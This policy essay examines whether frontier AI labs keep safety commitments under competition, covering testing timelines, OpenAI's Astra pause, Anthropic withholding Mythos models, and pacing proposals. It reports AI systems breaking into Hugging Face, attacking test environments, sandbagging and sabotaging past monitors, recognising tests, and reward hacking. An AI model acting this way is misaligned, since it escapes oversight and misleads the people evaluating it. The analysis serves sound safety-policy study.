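- The team warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results, that it would have little time to do so.

The first of these shows why the number of days is an imperfect measure. A company can do the same work in less time by paying more people to do it at once, but that doesn't help the people who must understand the results and decide what to do about them. OpenAI gave those people less time too.

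According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside testers had access to various versions of the model from early March, about ten weeks before its public launch. They continued testing until late June, more than a month after the launch. OpenAI published the system card, its name for a model card, on 8 August, 87 days after the launch.

OpenAI was level or slightly ahead when it did this, since Anthropic took first place on Epoch AI's index only in June. Rivalry could still have influenced the release date, because GPT-4o came out the day before Google's annual developer conference. Inexperience with a new testing process is another plausible cause. OpenAI promised to allow more time in the future.

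Some former employees thought the problem was more general. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on risks from far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet release dates. If they were right, the pressure had built up while OpenAI was usually in the lead.

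### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The report relied on eight people who were either OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). GPT-4 had undergone six months of testing, but testers had only days for o3. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes a current tester calling this "reckless".

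Although the timing suggests that OpenAI was reacting to Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro 17 days earlier, it must have cut some outside testers' time from months to days well before then. METR had only six days with o1-preview in September 2024 and seven with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, when OpenAI was still ahead. OpenAI's motive is also uncertain. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, it wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, whereas City AM wrote that it was racing to stay ahead of them.

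METR said it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple tools. Many readers took this as confirmation that OpenAI was cutting testing time, but METR had more time to test o3 than o1 and had not meant to suggest otherwise, according to a correction in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*.

GPT-4 may be a poor baseline, too. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, seven months before release, but did not say how long each had access. GPT-4 was also a much larger step beyond earlier models than most later releases have been.

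OpenAI rejected the suggestion that it had compromised on safety. Four days after the Financial Times report, it announced the faster tests in its revised framework. It said that better reasoning methods let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that automated tests could keep up with that pace. This is a reasonable answer for familiar dangers, because shortening a test doesn't weaken it if software can run thousands of questions overnight and grade the model's answers as well as an expert could.

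Automation helps less when nobody has yet designed the right test. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) concludes that testers with one to three weeks can usually find only obvious weaknesses. They can run existing tests and try basic tricks, but they rarely have time to invent new methods, build tools suited to the model or repeat tests that went wrong. They are most likely to miss a new model's unfamiliar abilities. Longer tests add delay, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so that the version it releases differs from the one outsiders examined.

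### How much time outside testers get

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, is the most useful comparison across companies. Claude Opus 4.6 compiled it from public documents, and a person spot-checked it. The table below combines some of its figures with each developer's position on Epoch AI's index, based on released models.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time | Developer's position during testing |
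|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Behind |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Ahead |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | METR | About a week | Behind |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | Probably behind for most of it |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Ahead |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | A week at most | Behind |
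| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Ahead |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | Behind |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Behind |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days | Ahead |

The first figure for o3 comes from OpenAI and the second from METR. Google has disclosed little. It said outside testers had "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024, and the compilation has no figure for any later Gemini model.

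Anthropic was behind in every case and never gave these testers much more than a week, while OpenAI was usually ahead and sometimes gave them two or three weeks. We would expect this pattern if lagging labs cut testing time. But OpenAI also gave testers about a week on two occasions when it was ahead, and it gave METR more time with o3, when it was probably behind, than with GPT-4.5. The difference may therefore reflect the two companies' habits more than their rank. Anthropic was never ahead in this sample, so we can't separate the two explanations using this table.

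Even Anthropic, the company best known for caution, gave outsiders little time. It described the arrangement for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it would have needed much longer to develop the necessary experiments.

Nearly all these periods are shorter than the minimum of 20 business days that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes as appropriate for most such tests. GPT-5 came closest. METR first received it four weeks (20 business days) before release but spent only three of those weeks on its evaluation.

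These figures cannot show a trend for the industry. Companies disclose some testing periods and not others, the testers were looking for different dangers, and a tester with access for a week may have worked on the model for only part of that time. The figures also exclude the time developers' own staff spent on tests.

### OpenAI's code red after Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 and took the lead from OpenAI. Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff 13 days later, on 1 December. Ten days after that, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and retook first place on Epoch AI's index.

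Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* cites a report by The Verge that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but moved the date forward under pressure from competitors. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* reported that some employees apparently wanted a delay to develop the model further. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, disputed that the code red had determined the date. She said the company had been working on GPT-5.2 for many months and the code red had only helped, Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*. Executives said some business customers had been trying the model for several weeks, so OpenAI had a working version before Altman's memo.

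Both accounts can be partly true, because a company can finish a model in November and still bring its release forward in December. If The Verge is right, OpenAI brought the release forward by three weeks at most. Nobody has reported that it shortened safety testing to do so. Simo said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety procedures. The customers' trials don't show whether safety testing was shortened, since a law firm's software supplier checks whether a model is useful, not whether it could help someone build a weapon.

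The projects OpenAI postponed were commercial. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) lists advertising, online shopping and, to a lesser extent, AI agents. OpenAI gave up near-term revenue to put more people and computing power into ChatGPT and the models behind it. A company with other projects to postpone can respond to a rival without changing its safeguards, but a smaller lab with a single product would have fewer such options.

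This episode is the clearest case of a developer speeding up soon after it lost the lead, but it doesn't clearly show that OpenAI loosened its commitments. ChatGPT still had more than 800 million weekly users and over four times as many website visits as Gemini, though its traffic had fallen from October to November. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI had 27% of the business market and Anthropic had 40%, which OpenAI disputed. Altman may have been responding to the lost lead, the fall in traffic, or competition for business customers.

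OpenAI declares emergencies even when it is not behind. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said the company had called a code red several times before, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). One was a response to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had not overtaken OpenAI on Epoch AI's index. Kahn and colleagues report that Altman thinks of a new competitor as something like a pandemic, which a company must fight before it spreads. A leader with that attitude will hurry whenever a rival gets close. But OpenAI has also slowed down for safety reasons, as when it paused some of its training in 2026.

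### What developers would have to publish

No developer publishes the interval between finishing a model and releasing it in a way that outsiders can compare. "Finished" is hard to define, because a company may keep adjusting a model until the day of release. To tell whether a lab takes less care when it falls behind, outsiders would need five things for each major model:

1. The date on which the developer had a version it considered ready to release, and the date of release.
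2. The dates on which each group of testers had access, and how the version they tested differed from the released one.
3. The hours of expert work and the computing power spent on tests, and how often automated tests gave the same answer as experts.
4. The time that decision-makers had between receiving the results and approving the release.
5. The planned release date, with any changes made after a rival released a model.

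Some of this would be easy to add to existing reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers. Under that standard, developers would already identify the exact version they tested and state how long they allowed for interpreting the results before deployment. A planned release date is more commercially sensitive, but a company could disclose it afterwards.

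Dates before release will matter less if outsiders examine models throughout development. METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the same window, 16 February to 16 March, for all four companies, whatever their rank or release plans. A fixed window still leaves gaps because developers often start using new models internally between assessments, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

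## When commitments held under competitive pressure

Developers sometimes stay careful despite competition. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot each delayed a model, restricted access to it or made it worse at hacking, although a rival could have used the chance to get ahead. OpenAI's case is the closest test of a safety framework, because the company had promised in writing to stop work under certain conditions and then had to decide whether those conditions applied.

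### OpenAI slows work on Astra

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, while engineers isolated its test environments and extended its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff then reviewed the stopped work piece by piece to decide what could safely resume.

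On 6 August OpenAI concluded from tests that it could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was pausing any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, while the rest of the work continued.

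On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold. The hold delayed later versions of Astra, which the run was meant to train, but not the model OpenAI was about to release. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and on 3 September, 27 days after first announcing the danger, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

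Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called the pause the first time OpenAI had halted parts of AI development over safety concerns. Outside experts estimated the computing cost of investigating the break-in at $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI also had to pay for the computing power its new monitors used. An OpenAI spokesperson said the pause and the extra safety work had delayed Astra by some weeks, but the company did not say how much revenue it had lost. Work on customer products continued throughout.

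OpenAI also restricted the model it released. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. The group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI planned to admit more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For everyone else, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

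Strict safeguards can drive customers away. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Hugging Face said it had turned to a Chinese open-source model while responding to the break-in because Anthropic's models refused to help. OpenAI also regards defensive cybersecurity as an important source of revenue, so it was restricting a product it wanted to sell, although a programme for approved defenders is also a way to sell it.

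### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, but the framework did not contain such a standard. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI wrote at the time that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability, but Astra reached it before the update.

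On a strict reading, OpenAI should therefore have stopped all development of Astra until it had written the missing standard. It stopped only some.

OpenAI has two possible defences. First, the duty to halt applies to models that have reached the threshold, and in early August OpenAI knew only that it could not rule out a Critical ability. Second, the rule requires the company to specify safeguards, not to finish installing them, and OpenAI listed new controls when it announced the finding. If that list was enough, the halt could have ended on the day it began, which makes the promise much weaker than the word "halt" suggests.

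OpenAI did more than this lenient reading required, since it kept work on hold until the new controls were in place. It also acted before it was certain, instead of continuing to train while it ran more tests. But it restarted the largest run four days before announcing that Astra was Critical, and it did not publish a general standard that outsiders could use to check the decision. OpenAI kept much of the substance of its commitment, but nobody outside the company can establish that it fully met the framework.

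The framework also required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, both during development and before release. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards met this standard. In one evaluation, it gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and checked whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

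OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra's written reasoning was less useful for catching misbehaviour than its predecessor's. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI was relying on such monitors as a second line of defence. Six days after the release, it amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify that a lack of observed failures did not prove the model would be reliable in other settings.

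Axios explained in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework when it released Astra, because its models were reaching thresholds that had once described hypothetical dangers. The old framework also mainly covered model releases, but the July break-in happened before release. OpenAI wanted the new version to cover training and deployment together.

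This timing resembles Anthropic's habit of changing rules shortly before they might apply, but OpenAI applied the old rule, at least in part, and released Astra under it. The rewrite could still loosen OpenAI's commitment if it replaces the duty to halt with something more flexible.

### Whether OpenAI was behind at the time

OpenAI's and Anthropic's released models were still about level in early August. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1. The companies' earlier models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, were also nearly tied. Another set of Epoch AI estimates put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead of Fable 5, 161.3 to 161.0.

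OpenAI looked worse on some other measures. When Claude Opus 5 came out in July, it topped Artificial Analysis's index, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 and Fable 5 tied at 161 on Epoch AI's software engineering tests, ahead of GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller OpenAI model. A manager at OpenAI could reasonably have believed the company was slightly behind in the skills that business customers paid for.

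But OpenAI also had Astra, which went on to score about four points more than the company's previous best model. That is roughly four months of progress at the usual pace, so a delay of a few weeks offset only part of the gain. When it came out, Astra beat Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.1 on most of the comparisons OpenAI published, as Patience (2026) noted in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI could not have known in August how good Fable 5.1 would be, but it knew it had a much stronger model of its own nearly ready.

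The case is therefore evidence that close rivalry doesn't always make a lab abandon its precautions. It is weaker evidence about how a lab would act if it were clearly behind and had nothing better in development.

OpenAI paused without its main rival. On 14 August, four days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic published a 186-page report concluding that it did not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* described this as a reversal of the two companies' usual roles.

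### Anthropic withholds its Mythos models

Anthropic showed restraint for longer, though it had made no promise that required it. It had Mythos-class models in February 2026. In April it gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview and began an initiative worth more than $100 million to help secure critical software, according to Epoch AI. It did not release a Mythos-class model to the general public until 9 June, when Claude Fable 5 came out with stronger protections against hacking. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, called that release "deliberately more conservative", Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

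Judging by public releases, Anthropic was falling further behind during those months. In early February its best released model trailed OpenAI's by about one point on Epoch AI's index. After OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, the gap was 5.8 points, or about five months of progress. Anthropic could probably have closed most or all of that gap by releasing a model it already had.

The company's released models were behind its competitors', but Amodei said its unreleased ones were several months ahead. Its business was growing quickly despite its public rank, and it could charge the selected organisations for access, so waiting threatened its finances less than the gap in scores suggests.

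Sceptics doubted that the restriction was necessary. Some pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. This suggests that Anthropic may have overestimated the danger, or gained publicity by emphasising it. But a few weeks without a catastrophe are weak evidence about the risk of a rare one, and GPT-5.5 had its own safeguards. Anthropic also had to decide in February, more than two months before anyone could see how GPT-5.5's release would go.

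On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July, as Lawfare described in October 2026. The 19-day withdrawal was not voluntary restraint, and it began after Anthropic had decided its safeguards were good enough. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) noted that OpenAI opened its next model to the public only days after Fable 5's return. OpenAI had limited that model's initial release at the government's request.

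Anthropic has not fully lifted its own restriction, since organisations still have to apply for the Mythos versions of its models.

### Moonshot gives up some hacking ability

Moonshot was behind the frontier. Its Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored 157.3 on Epoch AI's index, which put it about four and a half months behind Fable 5. In October it released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

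The method suits a company that publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Once other people have the weights, they can run the model without the developer's monitoring and can often train it to stop refusing. Teaching the model knowledge it never acquired is harder, although someone with suitable data could do it. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, less than two weeks after the release, and cannot take them back if it later finds that it made a mistake.

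The 9.5-point drop roughly doubled the share of the test's tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But its predecessor had scored only 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still made a much more capable hacking model available to anyone.

Kimi K3.1 Pro led open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on 3 December despite its worse result on cyberattack skills, as Sebastian Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Most customers want a model that can write software or answer questions, and few need one that can attack computer systems. Moonshot's decision shows that a lagging developer will sometimes accept a worse result on a dangerous skill, but it does not show that one would accept a long delay or a worse result on the skills most of its customers pay for.

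Moonshot is also not a safety-focused lab, so we cannot infer from its choice how such a lab would treat a strict promise under pressure. The choice does show that a company can take some care without a safety mission.

### Why they held back

The three developers were in different positions and gave up different things:

| Developer | Position | What it held back | Main cost | How long it lasted |
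|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Level with Anthropic by released models, with a stronger one nearly ready | Some training, then general access to advanced hacking abilities | A few weeks' delay, more computing and some interrupted work for users | Two weeks for some training; until 28 August for the largest run; limits on hacking abilities continued after release |
| Anthropic | Behind OpenAI by released models, but ahead by its own account | General access to models of the Mythos class | A large part of its lead | About four months; access to the Mythos versions is still limited |
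| Moonshot | Months behind the frontier, but strong among open-weight developers | Training material about cyberattacks | 9.5 points on a hacking test | Permanent for the published weights |

The table includes a developer that was behind, so rank alone does not explain this pattern. But the longest delay came from the company that believed it had a lead of several months. A leader can wait for as long as its lead lasts and still come first. Waiting, like long testing, is likely to put a developer at the greatest disadvantage in a close race. OpenAI was roughly in such a race in August, though its progress with Astra gave it some room to delay.

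The clearest example of a lagging lab accepting a burden to keep a commitment came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic was then about three and a half months behind OpenAI's o3. It released the model the same day it activated the safeguards, so keeping the commitment made the product slightly worse but did not delay its release.

The July break-in explains much of what OpenAI did. OpenAI's monitoring had not covered all the training and testing in which models used tools, and the company could hardly have carried on without repairs. It told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident, but that the incident had made them more urgent. Anthropic's models had also gained access to outside systems during tests, but Anthropic decided that it did not need to pause. It had decided to withhold Mythos months before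 any of these incidents became public.

Government attention probably mattered more in August than in the spring. Anthropic's experience in June had shown that the government could take a model off the market after release, which made a voluntary delay look less damaging. OpenAI told the Trump administration about its plan to delay Astra, and officials had briefed companies that week on a new process for reviewing models. There is no evidence that the government asked for the delay. Anthropic had begun withholding its Mythos models long before the order to withdraw them.

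Shared restraint explains the restrictions on hacking abilities better than it explains OpenAI's pause, which Anthropic did not join. A developer loses less by restricting a dangerous ability if its main rival restricts it too. OpenAI announced a restricted hacking model a week after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and by August both companies were giving selected partners early access to new models.

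OpenAI's own staff may also have influenced its decision to pause. Its head of safety systems and several other people who had worked on safety or ethics had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, considered the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and argued that more researchers would have left without it. Because OpenAI competes for a small number of experts, continuing at full speed could also have weakened its position.

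Developers also have selfish reasons to control hacking abilities that they may not have for other risks, because they may be among the first victims. A model that escapes from a test can damage its developer's own systems, and if it breaks into another company's systems, that company will notice. By contrast, an AI that speeds up AI research helps its developer compete. None of the three cases shows that a company would stop using such a system because it had crossed a threshold.

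### How much a short pause proves

A sceptic can argue that these companies gave up very little. OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and product work during its pause, and Astra came out less than a month after the first warning. Axios wrote of both leading labs that "neither is stopping". A company might also present repairs it had to make anyway as evidence of caution, especially when it is about to sell shares and critics are asking whether it can control its models.

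Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, took a more favourable view. She argued that pacing means taking "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard of safety, not waiting for a fixed period. On this view, a short pause is not a failure if the company fixed the problem quickly. A pause commitment should also work this way, ending when the safeguards are ready. A rule that required six months of delay after a two-week repair would give companies a reason to avoid finding problems.

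Toner's argument depends on whether the safeguards were ready, and OpenAI decided that for itself. Outsiders could not tell from the length of the pause whether engineers had met a strong standard in four weeks or a weak one. Freedman expected the length and strength of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify that its models are aligned. If verification takes much longer next time, the company will lose more by waiting, and a rival may release a better model before the work is finished.

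## What could keep a lagging lab to its commitments

OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot each decided for itself what to hold back and for how long. A lagging lab will find a commitment easier to keep if its rivals have to follow the same rule, outsiders can see when someone breaks it, and the rule still applies once the lab has fallen behind. Few existing or proposed arrangements meet all three conditions.

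### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The European Union's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to maintain a framework and send each update to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for general-purpose AI models.

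As Zhu points out, neither requires a developer to list every change. SB 53 also does not define "material modification." A company can therefore explain why it rewrote its framework without mentioning everything it loosened, as companies often did in the revisions Zhu examined. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each change.

SB 53 and the EU Code mainly make it visible when a lab loosens its commitments. A lagging lab could lower a threshold, cite competition as the reason and still meet SB 53's duty to explain the change. The EU Code goes somewhat further, since its signatories may proceed only if they themselves judge a model's risks acceptable.

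OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one company carries out these duties. The legal department oversees updates and assesses the framework at least once a year. Material updates go to a board committee "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring the committee's approval. OpenAI also publishes a changelog with its reasons within 30 days.

This legal framework has no competitor clause, so OpenAI would have to rewrite it before a rival's carelessness could count as an excuse under it. But it also lacks the Preparedness Framework's explicit duty to halt development at the Critical threshold. It mostly covers released models, and covers internal use only in some cases. A promise to stop training therefore remains largely voluntary, and OpenAI could probably drop it without having to justify the change under SB 53.

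Outsiders can also have trouble checking changes to the legal documents. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has a changelog covering four versions, but Zhu found that the company had removed the first three from its website. Readers can therefore see what Anthropic says it changed but cannot compare the texts.

SB 53 may not cover some models, because it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Anthropic used less than that for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). A definition based on computing power becomes less useful as developers learn to train capable models with less of it.

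Congress may replace the state rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most capable models to plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that it would also bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Outside review would make breaches easier to see, but its effect on a lagging lab would depend on whether reviewers could reject a weakened plan or only comment on it.

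### Proposals to slow everyone down

A rule that slows every developer would put a careful lab at less of a disadvantage. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in which they asked the US government to support an international effort on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given capability level is developed in a country or worldwide. The letter did not commit any company to slow down.

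Amodei published a more detailed plan on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), it has five parts:

1. Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally.
2. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
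4. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build a stronger one.
5. They would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

If Congress passed all five, the rules would bind American rivals and would still apply to a lab that fell behind. The evaluators would make breaches easier to detect, including during training.

The fourth part would set a company back further as AI contributed more to research. If a new model makes research 20% faster, a company that waits 75 days to use it loses about 15 days of research at the old speed, which could nearly erase a lead as small as Anthropic's in June 2026. If the model doubles the speed of research, the company loses 75 days. A lab that waited alone could easily lose its place, but the order of the labs would change much less if they all waited.

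A law that made labs wait before using a new model would help a laggard if it applied only to models that advance the frontier. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait applies only to such models, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Under such a law, the leader would have to wait, while a follower that reached the same level later could use its model immediately. A lagging lab could then catch up without cutting corners, which would make its other commitments easier to keep.

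### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

OpenAI proposed limits on capability instead of a fixed wait. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to cross certain limits until they can better understand and monitor AI. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). Eight days later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that the limits rise as developers demonstrate adequate safeguards.

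Pachocki did not specify what the first safety milestone would be, how to measure it or who would check it, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) noted. Until companies settle those questions, nobody can tell whether one has broken the agreement.

A common limit would generally help laggards, because the leader would reach it first and have to wait. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.156 per year since February 2026, compared with 0.022 per year before then. At the recent pace, a follower could close a gap of 0.02 in about seven weeks, rather than the 11 months it would have needed at the earlier pace. The leader could still benefit from reaching the limit first if it used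 the wait to finish its safeguards before anyone else.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed cooperation, but argued that perplexity is a poor basis for a limit by itself. It describes a model after pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns from large amounts of text. Reinforcement learning can then make the model much more capable without changing the pretraining score. Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models, reported by IT之家, shows how large the difference can be:

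| Model | Pretraining loss (log-perplexity) | Capability on Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. The plan would therefore favour a lab strong in reinforcement learning over one strong in pretraining, regardless of which was ahead overall.

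Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning. Poorly designed reinforcement learning can teach a model to chase a high score instead of doing what its developers intended. In Anthropic's automated tests, models with more pretraining had lower misalignment scores, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautioned that the larger models are also better at recognising tests, so part of the improvement may not be real.

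Another problem is that scores are hard to compare across companies. OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase, which rivals do not have. Scores also depend on how a developer divides text into pieces, as Zvi noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. An independent body could reduce this problem by testing every company's models on the same secret text and adjusting for how each developer divides it.

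Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up research. The combination would be harder to game than a single number, but it would leave more room for argument about whether a company had crossed the line, and a lagging lab would have a strong interest in concluding that it hadn't.

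### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026. The phrase usually means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Large companies can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than small ones, so rules requiring them could protect Anthropic and OpenAI from competitors.

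According to Common Dreams, researchers at the AI Futures Project argued that regulators do not know how to judge whether a model is safe and might give dangerous development "a stamp of approval". This could happen even if small competitors were not harmed.

The reply to Sacks is that the heaviest parts of the plan would fall on the companies with the strongest models. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and does not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. A firm mainly trying to shield itself would be unlikely to ask for either. The reply is weaker against the AI Futures Project's objection, which depends on whether the regulator has the expertise and will to block a model.

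Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agreed with much of the essay but judged Anthropic by its lobbying. He said the only federal bill it had supported would have overridden some state laws and made it hard for the government to block a model. He suggested writing the strong bill that Amodei described and seeing whether Anthropic backed it, which is a better test of the company's motives than the essay.

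### The antitrust obstacle

Companies could try to slow down together without waiting for Congress, but competition law limits what they can agree to. If rivals agree to delay products or restrict their quality, customers may pay more or get less, and a good motive does not automatically make the agreement legal. A company that decides on its own to slow down faces much less legal risk.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. The claim may fail, because public support for the same policy is not necessarily an agreement. But the lawsuit still gives company lawyers a reason to discourage detailed talks about release dates or capability limits.

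Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety discussions, while Altman said safety work could proceed without one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify which safety information companies may share, but a law requiring all of them to wait would make a private agreement largely unnecessary.

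### What a lab can do alone

A lab can make its own commitments harder to abandon. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, or explain why it has not, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It also aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators inside AI companies. These are policy proposals, and in its February rewrite Anthropic refused to adopt its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

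Outside evaluators could make a voluntary promise easier to check. Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for training its next model, so outsiders cannot confirm that the company delayed the training. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research, which is exempt from its 14-day wait. An evaluator with access to schedules and computing records could check both the delay and the exemptions. But Zvi reported that the labs have not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

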